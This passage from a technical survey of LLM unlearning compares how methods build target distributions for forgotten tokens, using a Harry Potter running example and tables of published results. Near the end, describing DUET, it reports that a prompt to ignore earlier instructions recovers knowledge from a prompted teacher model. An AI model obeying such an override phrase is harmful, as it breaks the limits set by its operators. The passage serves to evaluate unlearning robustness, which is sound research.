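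The mismatch is larger for ordinary words. In "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the word "are" would be likely under any competent model. If its probability is 0.95 both before and after retraining, a shift of 3 lowers it to 0.49 in the target, a shift of 10 to 0.0009, the uniform level to 0.00003, and removal to 0. All four targets make the word too unlikely, but the shift of 3 is the closest to the retrained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes the same point about whole forget examples, some of which a retrained model may predict correctly through generalisation.

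A test on MUSE-News appears to favour the uniform level. Vasilev and colleagues compared UNDIAL with a version of Unilogit that takes its targets from the original model, and they say the two differ only in how they lower the logit. The Unilogit version forgot more than UNDIAL at similar utility. If the methods differ only in how they lower the logit, UNDIAL must have used reverse KL in this test, as Unilogit does, instead of its usual cross-entropy.

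The comparison is also limited because the UNDIAL runs on MUSE-News used only fixed shifts of γ = 2, 4 and 8, whereas Unilogit's equivalent shift exceeds 8 for every token with an original probability above about 0.09. The result may therefore show only that larger shifts produce more forgetting. A fixed shift of 12 or 15 would have been a fairer baseline.

The Unilogit models also did not come close to their targets. A model that gave each forgotten token a probability of 1/32,000 would have a loss of 10.4 per token, far above the loss on normal unseen text, and its PrivLeak would be strongly positive. In every Unilogit run that Vasilev and colleagues report on MUSE-News, PrivLeak stayed below −99.7, almost unchanged from its value before unlearning. In these runs, the uniform level set the direction and strength of the training updates, and the learning rate and length of training determined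 how far the model moved toward the target. The runs are therefore weak evidence that 1/|V| is a good final probability for a forgotten token.

### Estimating a level from data

Instead of using a conventional level, one can estimate a level crudely from word frequencies. To measure success by guessing alone, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calculates how often a model's predictions would match a token drawn at random from the forget set. On TOFU this rate is about 0.01. It is not the probability of any particular token, but it shows how low the uniform level of 1/32,000 is, since even a model that ignored the context would guess correctly at about 300 times that rate.

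*FaLW* (2026) estimates the level for image classifiers and similar models. It assumes that the model should treat a forgotten example like unseen examples of the same class, and uses the model's probabilities on those examples as the reference. Yao's loss bands for language models, described in the previous section, apply similar logic to whole texts. The closest equivalent for single tokens would be to collect unseen passages in which "Ron" is the actual next word and record the probability the model gives it in each. The weakness is that such passages vary far more than pictures of one class do. "Ron" is easy to predict in a passage that has just mentioned him and nearly impossible to predict at the start of a sentence about someone new.

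Setting a ceiling requires less information than setting an exact level. The limit ρ in the work of Di Gennaro and colleagues is a ceiling, since it applies only to tokens that exceed it. A ceiling would also work in a target distribution. If it were 0.05, the probability of "Ron" would drop from 0.90 to 0.05, and a token already at 0.01 would stay there. UNDIAL with γ = 10 would lower that second token's probability to about 0.0000005 and Unilogit to 0.00003, although the model was already unlikely to produce it.

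## Deciding which tokens receive the freed probability

Removing "Ron" from the running example's target raises the probability of "Hermione" from 0.08 to 0.80. A student that matches this target no longer answers "Ron", but it is ten times as likely as before to answer "Hermione", Harry's other best friend in the same books. For other facts, the second most likely token may be a synonym of the forgotten word or another spelling of the same name.

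### The squeezing effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found the same shift in whole answers and call it the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one answer moves probability to answers that were already likely under the model, and many of these are rewordings of the first.

Their test used TOFU's 10% task and Llama 3.2 1B. They used the original model to generate many alternative answers to the forget questions, and sorted these by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%. A second language model judged how close each answer was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable answers were the closest. Answers from a model unlearned with NPO scored only slightly below the top 20%, and considerably higher than the retrained model's answers.

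Li and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the three bands during training. Both GA and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives. These gains lasted under NPO but later disappeared under GA as the model broke down.

One forget question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. NPO lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20. By these usual scores the model had forgotten the answer, yet it still replied correctly, "She mainly writes in English." A model that had never seen this author might also guess English, so the example is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it looks. The comparison with the retrained model is better evidence, since lucky guesses affect both models.

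### Pushing down the likeliest alternatives too

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, BS-T, spreads the downward push over several tokens. At each forget position it computes

t = (1 − λ)·e_y + λ·q

where e_y puts all its probability on the forgotten token y, q is the model's current distribution cut to its k most likely tokens and rescaled to add up to one, and λ sets the share of q. The loss is Σⱼ tⱼ ln pⱼ, which training minimises while holding t constant in the derivative. Li and colleagues call t a soft target, but the model moves away from it. BS-T is therefore a form of gradient ascent with several labels, and it has no endpoint. With λ = 0 it is plain gradient ascent.

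The derivative of this loss with respect to logit j is tⱼ − pⱼ. With k = 2 and λ = 0.2, the value that worked best in their tests, q is 0.92 for "Ron" and 0.08 for "Hermione", and t is 0.984 and 0.016. The first step lowers the logit of "Ron" by 0.084 and raises the logit of "Hermione" by 0.064, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 under gradient ascent.

At this position, BS-T slows the rise of the runner-up without reversing it. If S is the combined probability of the k likeliest tokens, each rival among them rises by pⱼ(1 − λ/S). A rival falls only when S is smaller than λ, which here means that the top k tokens together hold less than 20% of the probability. Li and colleagues nevertheless measured a steady decline in the probability of the likeliest alternative answers. Shared weights are a plausible reason, since a reworded answer repeats many words of the original, and training that lowers the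 probability of those words in the original also lowers it in the reworded answer.

Their ablation varied λ and k on TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.1 8B and scored each setting by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. The result peaked at 0.63 with λ = 0.2 and k = 10 and dropped significantly for smaller and larger λ. Changing k between 5 and 50 made little difference. GradDiff, the same method with λ = 0, scored 0.50.

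That is a large gain over gradient ascent with a retain loss, but NPO also scored 0.63 on this task. On MUSE-News, BS-T and NPO were within a point of each other on VerbMem, KnowMem and utility. The evidence that BS-T's answers differ from NPO's comes from the judge's scores, which are hard to interpret because the printed instructions describe 5 as both success and identical meaning. Success should mean that the two answers differ.

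A second version, BS-S, samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. It scored 0.64 on the same task. Once the likely answers are suppressed, some of the answers the model gives are incoherent. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the smaller Llama 3.2 1B produced a sentence ending in "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language".

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), or DiPO, creates two edited versions of the model's output distribution at each position, one with the high-confidence logits lowered and one with them raised. A preference loss then trains the model toward the first and away from the second. NPO, by comparison, has only a dispreferred answer to move away from.

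### Removing or flattening the top candidates

A true target distribution can also deal with the runner-up directly. In SHRED's second variant, Hu and colleagues remove the forgotten token and the *nucleus*, the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. They then rescale the probabilities of the most likely remaining tokens.

PALU, a method from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, keeps the top candidates but makes them equal. It applies the following loss to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase:

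L = (1/K) Σ (zᵢ − c)², summed over the K tokens that the original model ranked highest

The loss pulls all K logits toward the same value c and does not directly affect the rest. If the K tokens include both "Ron" and "Hermione", the two end up equally likely, with a probability that depends on c.

The table gives the resulting targets for the running example. Proportional redistribution here means removing only "Ron". The last two columns show the targets after flattening the top two tokens, with both logits set to their own mean (3.98) in one and to −7, a plausible mean for the logits of a full vocabulary, in the other.

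| Next token | Original | Proportional | Nucleus of 90% removed | Nucleus of 95% removed | Flattened, c = 3.98 | Flattened, c = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.0002 |
| Hermione | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.0002 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| the | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Removing the 90% nucleus leaves "Hermione" in the distribution because "Ron" alone accounts for 90% of the probability. If "Ron" had started at 0.89, the nucleus would have included both names. The rule therefore removes the fewest alternative tokens where the model is most confident, which is where it has memorised the text best.

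This is likely to matter on TOFU, where *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* found probabilities above 0.9 at 92.2% of positions. By default, SHRED edits only the half of the positions where the forgotten token is least likely. Even if that half included every position at or below 0.9, about 84% of the edited positions would still be above 0.9, and the two variants would give the same target at those positions. The 92.2% figure comes from LLaDA-8B and may differ in ordinary language models, but practitioners can measure the share for their own forget set in one forward pass.

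The opposite problem arises at uncertain positions. The nucleus may contain hundreds of tokens, including every word that would continue the sentence normally, so the target consists only of the tokens that held the last 10% of the probability.

Hu and colleagues recommend removing only the forgotten token when blocking the memorised wording is enough, and removing the nucleus when paraphrases must also be blocked. They publish no comparison of the two variants and say users have to test which one suits their case.

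### How many tokens to flatten, and to what level

Zhai and colleagues tested their choice of K on TOFU's 5% task with Llama 2 7B, trying values of 1, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and the full vocabulary. With K = 1, model utility collapsed to about 0.0001. It recovered quickly as K grew, and the results hardly changed beyond 5,000. They attribute the collapse to the Hermione problem, in which suppressing only the top token moves its probability to a synonym.

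That explanation is doubtful. A synonym in an answer about a forgotten author would hurt forgetting but not model utility, because model utility is measured without those authors. Flattening with K = 1 also sets much the same target as UNDIAL, whose runs did not collapse in this way.

Another possible cause is that the loss is averaged over K tokens, so the gradient on each logit is 2(zᵢ − c)/K. With c = −7, the gradient on "Ron" is 24.4 when K = 1 and 0.005 when K = 5,000. Unless the weight of the retain loss changed to match, the forget loss was far stronger in the K = 1 run than in the others, and the ablation confounds the number of tokens with the strength of the gradient.

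For Llama 2 13B, Zhai and colleagues give exact figures:

| Tokens flattened | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.570 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.572 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.587 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.585 |

All four forget-quality values are far above 0.05, so none of these runs differs detectably from the retrained model. The table supports the claim that flattening the whole vocabulary is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that 5,000 is better than 1,000.

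They also compared four levels for c: a uniform target, the mean of the top K logits, the mean of all the original model's logits, and the mean of all the current model's logits. The last gave the best balance, and the uniform target was too strict.

Their preferred settings flatten the top 5,000 logits to the mean. If the logits of a 32,000-token vocabulary are spread roughly evenly around that mean, the flattened tokens fall below the token ranked 5,001st, which keeps its original logit and becomes the most likely next token. A model that reached this target would write nonsense at these positions.

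The published answers from the PALU model are fluent. For example, when prompted for an author born in Astana, it generated "everybody's favorite science fiction writer, Bart Popov". Training therefore evidently stops well short of the target distribution, as it did for Unilogit on MUSE-News.

### Maximum entropy

The simplest option is to divide the freed probability equally among all tokens. Yuan and colleagues do this by training the model to maximise the entropy of each next-token distribution on the forget set, while training it as usual on the retain set. They call the combination ME+GD.

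They favor a uniform distribution because the retrained model tends to give false answers. They argue that such answers create legal risk, because a person who asked for deletion cannot tell whether a false statement comes from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary errors. Others may also believe and spread the false answer, forcing that person to reveal the truth to correct it. A uniform distribution favors no answer, and the practitioner can specify it without knowing anything about the data.

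However, their forgetting score favours this choice. It averages five measures on the forget set, including overlap with the true answer and similarity to the original output. They measure word diversity only on the retain set, so random text in reply to a forget question carries no penalty.

Implementations of "maximum entropy" can differ a good deal in strength. Maximising the entropy H directly is the same as minimising reverse KL to the uniform distribution, and its push on logit j is −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H). Using the uniform distribution as a target for cross-entropy corresponds to forward KL, with a push of 1/|V| − pⱼ. Both have the same endpoint, but they start very differently:

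| Probability of "Ron" | Entropy maximisation | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 down | 0.90 down |
| 0.999 | 0.008 down | 1.00 down |

In the second row, the other three tokens share the remaining 0.001 in their original proportions. Entropy maximisation therefore has the same weakness as gradient ascent on strongly memorised text. AdamW can compensate for a loss that is small overall, but not for one that is much smaller than the retain loss.

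*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) avoids these vanishing gradients with a loss that drives the gaps between logits toward zero, without computing a softmax. Equal logits give a uniform distribution, so the endpoint is again the same.

They also replace the fixed weight on the retain loss with a limit of (1 + α) times the loss's initial value. If the loss starts at 0.50 and α is 0.1, the limit is 0.55. After a warm-up period, each step changes the weight by a learning rate times the retain loss minus the limit. A loss of 0.65 raises the weight by 0.10 times the learning rate, and a loss of 0.50 lowers it by 0.05 times the learning rate, down to a minimum of zero. This keeps training from being used to improve retained ability that is already good enough.

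Entesari and colleagues warn against over-forgetting because even the retrained model's loss on the forget set isn't extreme. A uniform endpoint fits poorly with that warning. On TOFU, a model with exactly uniform outputs would give right and wrong answers the same length-adjusted probability, so every truth ratio would be 1. The retrained model's ratios vary from question to question, and the forget quality score would reflect this difference.

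Zhai and colleagues ran the constrained method as a baseline on TOFU's 5% task and got mixed results. With Llama 2 7B, forget quality was 0.002 and a fluency score fell to 0.48, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality was 0.52 and fluency was 0.81. They tuned their own method on the same benchmark, so the comparison may understate how well the constrained method can perform.

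An entropy loss can also have almost no effect. When Vasilev and colleagues tested ME on RWKU, the forgetting score was 68.1, compared with a baseline of 68.4 (lower means more forgotten). This result doesn't show whether a uniform target is a good one, because the model barely changed and so never got close to that target.

Other runs on RWKU show that flattening can work there. *What Should LLMs Forget* includes PALU as a baseline with Llama 3 8B, where it reduced the forgetting score from 76.9 to 38.0 and the score on neighbouring facts from 87.6 to 76.6. The same work adds an entropy term to its own reinforcement learning method, applied only at the words that carry the answer. Its ablation used two training algorithms:

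| Algorithm | Entropy term | Forgetting (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | No | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| GRPO | Yes | 22.1 | 65.3 |

The entropy term produced more forgetting with both algorithms, but lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 2.3 and 5.1 points. With PPO, most of the extra forgetting was on adversarial prompts, where the score fell from 39.0 to 26.8. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, the score rose from 24.2 to 27.6, meaning the model recovered slightly more of the forgotten facts.

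### What spread to aim for

All these methods treat a token's rank as a sign of its connection to the forgotten fact. Li and colleagues found some support for this in whole answers, where the most likely alternatives were the closest in meaning, but it is less certain for single tokens. In the running example, the runner-up is "Hermione", and removing it helps. If the runner-up were "a", the start of a harmless answer such as "a pair of classmates", removing it would damage ordinary language without helping the model forget the fact. Reading the top few alternatives at a sample of forget positions is an easy way to find out which case is more common.

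*What Should LLMs Forget* offers a reference for the overall spread without needing a retrained model. If unlearning should leave the model as it would be without the knowledge, its behaviour on facts it cannot know is a guide to how it should behave afterwards. GPT-5.5 wrote 50 question-answer pairs about invented facts in the style of RWKU, and the paper compares the original model's distributions at the answer words with those for 50 real facts.

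| Average at the answer words | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.42 | 3.96 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the five likeliest tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 |

An entropy of 1.42 is equivalent to an even choice among about 4 tokens, and 3.96 to an even choice among about 52. The model is clearly less certain about invented facts, and *What Should LLMs Forget* treats this as grounds for maximising entropy. The figures support a more limited conclusion, because a uniform distribution over this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.8, three times the value for invented facts. Even without the answer, the model still favours places for a birthplace and names for a surname, and it gives half of its probability to five candidates. Making the distribution uniform would also remove this general knowledge about what kind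 of answer fits.

Fifty questions and one model are a small sample, and the reference may not transfer exactly. After unlearning facts about Stephen King, a model may still know that he is an American novelist, which narrows the plausible answers more than an invented name would. The reference also does not address the concern that Yuan and colleagues raise, because a model whose most likely token has a probability of 0.25 will still pick that token under greedy decoding and give a fluent false answer.

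A practitioner can easily repeat the measurement on another model and build a target to match it. One way is to remove the forgotten token and divide the remaining logits by a temperature above 1, which makes their probabilities more even. In the running example, a temperature of 2 changes the target from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.59 for "Hermione", 0.26 for "a" and 0.15 for "the". On a full vocabulary, the practitioner would raise the temperature until the average entropy reached the value measured on invented facts. "Hermione" would still be the most probable token, so a runner-up that carries the forgotten knowledge has to be removed as well. None of the ablations above tested this combination.

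## Building the target from a second model or an altered text

Editing a model's own output well requires knowing which tokens carry the knowledge to be forgotten, and a token's rank in the distribution is only a rough guide. Other methods get this information from a second model, or from the original model's predictions on an altered version of the text.

The approach began with Eldan and Russinovich (2023), who asked in *Who's Harry Potter?* what a model never trained on the Harry Potter books would have predicted for each token in them. They call this the generic prediction. In their example, Llama 2 7B gave nearly all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". They reasoned that reversing the training loss would only leave "Hermione" as the top prediction. It would also harm ordinary language, because penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is"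 would mostly damage the model's grasp of "my name is".

### A model that knows the text better

Untraining a model is hard, but training it further is easy. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on the books (2.1 million tokens) and on another million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. The resulting reinforced model turned to Harry Potter even without a cue, completing "His best friends were" with the names of Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits rise during this extra training are probably the ones tied to the books, so the method lowers them:

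v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose. The parameter α sets how far they fall, and Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5.

The table applies the formula to the running example under three invented outcomes of the extra training. "A" and "the" do not rise in any of them.

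| Next token | Original | Both names rise by 1 | Both names rise by 0.5 | "Hermione" rises by 2, "Ron" falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Hermione | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.000004 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the first outcome, the formula lowers the probability of both names, which editing only the forgotten token cannot do. The other two outcomes match failures that Eldan and Russinovich describe. When the context already names a major character, the original model gives the continuation such a high probability that further training barely changes it. When the reinforced model has learned that "Hermione" fits a passage better than "Ron", the formula suppresses "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely than before.

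Another weakness of the ReLU is that adding a constant to all of a model's logits can change which of them appear to have risen. If every logit of the reinforced model in the first outcome were lower by 1, the model would make the same predictions, but no logit would have risen and the correction would vanish. Removing the ReLU fixes this problem, as does keeping it and subtracting each model's average logit before the comparison.

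### Replacing the names

The second method needs no extra model. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list expressions peculiar to them, each with a generic substitute. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries, which include replacing "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball" and "Harry" with "Jon". The original model's predictions on the translated text become the targets for the same positions in the untranslated text. The original model is unlikely to predict "magic" after "Jon studies", so training on these targets teaches the model not to predict "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" either.

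The text that the student reads keeps its original names because the aim is to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic". Giving "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon" would not be enough, since a user could swap the names in the prompt and translate the answer back.

Translation creates an inconsistency when a name appears twice. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the target for the last word is "Jon", so the model learns to introduce Harry as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that this produced inconsistent completions. They therefore excluded every repeat of a translated term within a block of text from the loss, and lowered the logits of substitutes that had already appeared. An implementation must also track positions, because a name and its substitute may have different numbers of tokens.

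The full method combines the two techniques. It uses the original model's logits on the translated text as the baseline in the formula and compares them with the reinforced model's logits on the untranslated text. The difference includes the effects of both the names and the extra training, so it can be large even where the extra training alone changed the logits little.

Eldan and Russinovich kept only the most likely token from the resulting distribution and used it as an ordinary training label, which is equivalent to a target with all its probability on that token. In one passage, the label for "Ron" is "her" and the label for "wands" is "gaze". Using only the top token makes weak corrections counterproductive. In the third column of the table above, the formula lowers "Ron" to 0.74, but "Ron" is still the most likely token, so it becomes the label and training makes it more likely.

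### What the experiment found

The final fine-tuning took about 150 gradient steps. Eldan and Russinovich report in one place that it took about one GPU-hour and in another that it took half an hour on four GPUs, compared with 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training. Training the reinforced model took additional compute and ran for three epochs, compared with two for the final run.

To measure forgetting, they wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help. They computed a familiarity score from the completions, counting details unique to the books five times as much as typical themes such as wizards. The table compares the full method with name replacement alone, tuned to reach the same familiarity score.

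| Model | Familiarity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.290 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| Both devices | 0.007 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| Name replacement only | matched | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The last three columns are standard tests of reasoning and common sense. Name replacement evidently causes most of the forgetting, and adding the reinforced model reduces the accompanying loss of general ability. The reinforced model alone had little effect, since no setting reduced familiarity by more than "a factor of 0.3", which probably means 30%, and the resulting model still answered the question about Harry's best friends.

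The fully trained model completed that sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability that "magic" follows "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. One-word labels may explain part of this concentration, because training on them does not reward spreading probability over several plausible continuations.

Eldan and Russinovich also found leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and supplied the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They considered these leaks encyclopedia-level knowledge and released the model so that others could look for more. They expected the method to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas.

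Later tests of re-implementations found more knowledge left behind. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) applied the method to TOFU with α = 3 and measured how well it hid that the model had trained on the forgotten authors. The method scored 0.51, against 0.98 for the retrained model. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate how well answers protected facts about real people. The method scored 0.75 out of 1, the lowest of the eight rated. That version left out the reinforced model, however, so the score reflects only name replacement.

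### Distilling the whole shifted distribution

*RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reinforced model but drops the name replacement. Its teacher uses the same ReLU formula with α = 8, and the student learns from the teacher's full distribution instead of its top token. A correction that lowers the probability of "Ron" from 0.90 to 0.74 therefore still trains the student to make "Ron" less likely. The practitioner must supply the forget texts and train the reinforced model, but needs no dictionary or retain set.

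As the method's name indicates, it uses reverse KL. The ablation on TOFU, with Llama 2 7B, kept the teacher and replaced this with forward KL:

| Authors to forget | Forget quality, reverse KL | Forget quality, forward KL | Answer probability, reverse KL | Answer probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.00000001 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

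Wang and colleagues scored each run at the epoch where its forget quality first peaked. Finding that epoch requires the retrained model, so the table shows what the method can reach rather than what a practitioner would get by stopping at a fixed time.

In one test case, the question is where the invented author Hina Ameen was born, and the correct answer is Karachi. The student trained with reverse KL answered Lahore, and its five most likely completions were all Pakistani cities other than Karachi. For the student trained with forward KL, Karachi was still the third most likely completion. The reverse-KL student had lost the fact but kept the general knowledge that made a Pakistani city plausible.

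When Wang and colleagues used the teacher directly as the unlearned model, it scored low on both forget quality and utility, especially on reworded answers. They suggest that the original model had already learned the forget set so well that further training added little that generalised. The student outperformed the teacher, so it cannot simply have copied the teacher. As with Unilogit on MUSE-News, the target seems to have been useful mainly as a direction for training.

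It is unclear why the reinforced model worked on TOFU after doing so little for Harry Potter. Wang and colleagues used a larger α, more epochs and full distributions. TOFU's facts also come from a short fine-tuning run, whereas Harry Potter appeared throughout Llama 2's training data. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

### Averaging over several names

Liu and colleagues developed the name replacement for a narrower task, in which the model should forget one person but keep everything else in the documents about that person. Forgetting the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach should not erase the fact that Rantzau, his birthplace, is in Holstein.

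Their justification comes from causal inference. Facts about Wattenbach influence both the words before a given position and the word that follows, so they act as a hidden common cause. The standard way to remove such an influence is to average over all the values the cause could have taken:

p(y | do(x)) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) · p(e)

Here e is one possible set of facts about the person, and p(e) is its probability. The model knows only the true facts about Wattenbach, but it can supply other sets of facts if it treats him as somebody else. In practice, the procedure has four steps:

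1. Replace the person's name throughout the document with another name.
2. Add an instruction to complete a passage about the new person, and record the original model's next-token probabilities.
3. Wherever the document mentions the person, move the probability of the replacement name back to the real one.
4. Repeat with other names and average the probabilities.

The student then trains on the original document toward this average, using forward KL.

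The steps correct three faults of the original name replacement. Without step 3, the student tended to answer about the replacement person instead. After training with "Donald Trump" as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin, it answered a question about her birth name with Trump's. The instruction in step 2 helps when other facts in the document conflict with the new name. Without it, the student made up more information and resisted attacks less well. Averaging in step 4 reduces dependence on any single replacement. If each of three names led the model to give a different town a probability of 0.6, the average would give each town 0.2, and none would become the new false answer.

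For TOFU, Liu and colleagues made two more changes. They changed the first part of a name when building the target for the rest, because the original method did not train on the tokens inside a name, and a model that has never heard of an author should find the surname hard to predict. They also replaced book titles with similar ones, such as *Shale Stories* with *Slate Tales*, so that the model could still infer what a book was about.

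The number of names, N, is the main control. The ablation included 30 runs for each value of N, using five pairs of people and six sets of replacement names. Larger values gave fewer invented answers and fewer bad runs. As the average flattens, responses such as "I don't know" start to appear. The student also gave these responses to questions, although it had trained only on encyclopedia pages. In the main tests, with N = 20, it responded to more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by stating that the information was unavailable.

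On TOFU's 10% task, the version with one name matched the retrained model better than the version with several. Averaging over names pushes truth ratios toward 1, as a uniform target would, while the retrained model still assigns higher probability to particular answers. Using many names therefore suits practitioners who want the model to admit ignorance, and using one suits those who want to imitate retraining.

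Besides the documents, the method needs a list of names and a tool that finds every mention of the person, but no retain texts. Obscure names worked best. Training took less than ten minutes per model on two GPUs, though building the target requires one pass over each document for every name. The evidence covers only lesser-known people, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month. They considered it impractical to remove knowledge of celebrities without damaging the model, because that knowledge is spread over many documents. The same limit would presumably have excluded Harry Potter.

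### Correcting a large model with two small ones

Retraining a large model is too expensive, but retraining a small one may not be. Merchant and Levy train two small models, p with the forget texts and q without them, and add the difference between their logits to those of the large model P:

v = v_P + α · (v_q − v_p)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies P's probability for each token by (q/p)^α and rescales. Suppose that p gives "Ron" 0.70, "Hermione" 0.20, "a" 0.07 and "the" 0.03, while q gives both names 0.05, "a" 0.60 and "the" 0.30. The corrected probabilities are then:

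| Next token | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Hermione | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| the | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The correction can raise a token's logit as well as lower it, and adding a constant to all of either model's logits has no effect. In this example, α = 1 leaves "Ron" too likely because the small model p is less certain of the name than P is.

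The TOFU results follow the same pattern. Merchant and Levy corrected an 8-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter models. Utility is relative to the original model, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores. Higher is better for all four.

| Setting | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| α = 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
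| α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| α = 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| α = 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The best α was 1.5 for the 1-billion-parameter pair and 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter models, as one would expect if larger models memorise more like P does. The overall score barely changes between α = 1.5 and α = 4, but privacy drops from 0.95 to 0.63 as the model forgets more than it would with retraining. Tuning α on the overall score alone could therefore easily overshoot.

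A second variant suppresses the k tokens whose logits diverge most, regardless of the size of the difference. With k = 20, it scored 0.85 overall, higher than the retrained model, because its forgetting score was 0.80 compared with the retrained model's 0.53. If the aim is to imitate retraining, exceeding the retrained model's forgetting score is itself an error.

Both variants correct the model's output at inference time without changing its weights. Merchant and Levy also distilled the first variant into the large model, training only on the forget set. The distilled model scored 0.73 overall, with 0.89 for privacy and 0.95 for utility, so it kept most of the gain.

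Running the small models adds about 2n/N to the computation, where n and N are the numbers of parameters in a small model and the large one. Two 1-billion-parameter models add 20% to the cost of a 10-billion-parameter one. Distillation removes this cost but needs training. By their formula, it pays off once the model has processed more than

e · d · (1 + 3N/2n)

tokens, where d is the size of the forget set and e is the number of training epochs. For MUSE-News, with 0.8 million tokens to forget, ten epochs, and models of 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, that is 104 million tokens, which a popular service would exceed quickly.

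The right training data for the small models depends on the relative sizes of the forget and retain sets. On MUSE-News, where the two sets are of similar size, p was trained on the forget set and q on the retain set. TOFU's retain set is nine times larger than its forget set, so the same arrangement would have mixed the effect of the forgotten authors with that of longer training. For TOFU, p was therefore trained on both sets and q on the retain set alone. The small models should also come from the same family as the large one. With small models from three other families, which split text into different tokens, the best overall scores on TOFU were 0.56 to 0.59, well below 0.78, though Merchant and Levy describe these results as competitive.

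The greater difficulty is that q is a small retrained model. To forget knowledge from the original training, someone would still have to find all the relevant documents and leave them out when training q. Using a small model reduces the computation but doesn't make those documents easier to find.

ULD, an earlier method, uses one auxiliary model instead of two. It trains this model to memorize the forget texts and subtracts its logits from the large model's. In Merchant and Levy's TOFU tests, ULD scored only 0.40 overall, with a utility of 0.42.

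### Teachers made by a prompt

A prompt can also turn the original model into a teacher. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) puts an instruction before each question telling the teacher to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student sees the question without the instruction and learns to respond as the teacher does. The practitioner supplies only the instruction, some questions about the forbidden topic and some unrelated ones. For Harry Potter, the 100 forget questions total 1,319 tokens, compared with about 1.4 million for the books.

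DUET compares raw logits instead of probabilities. For each question, it takes the K tokens with the highest teacher logits and applies a Huber loss to the gap between the teacher's and student's logits on each. This loss grows with the square of small gaps but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme logits cannot dominate. The same loss applies to the unrelated questions, where the instruction should have little effect on the teacher's logits.

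With Llama 3.2 3B, overlap with the correct answers on 500 Harry Potter questions fell from 40.0 to 6.0, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 61.5. Overlap on unrelated questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3. The teacher scored 4.5 on the forget questions, but a prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised its score back to 37.6. The same prompt raised the student's score only to 7.3.

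The ablations show how much depends on the wording of the instruction:

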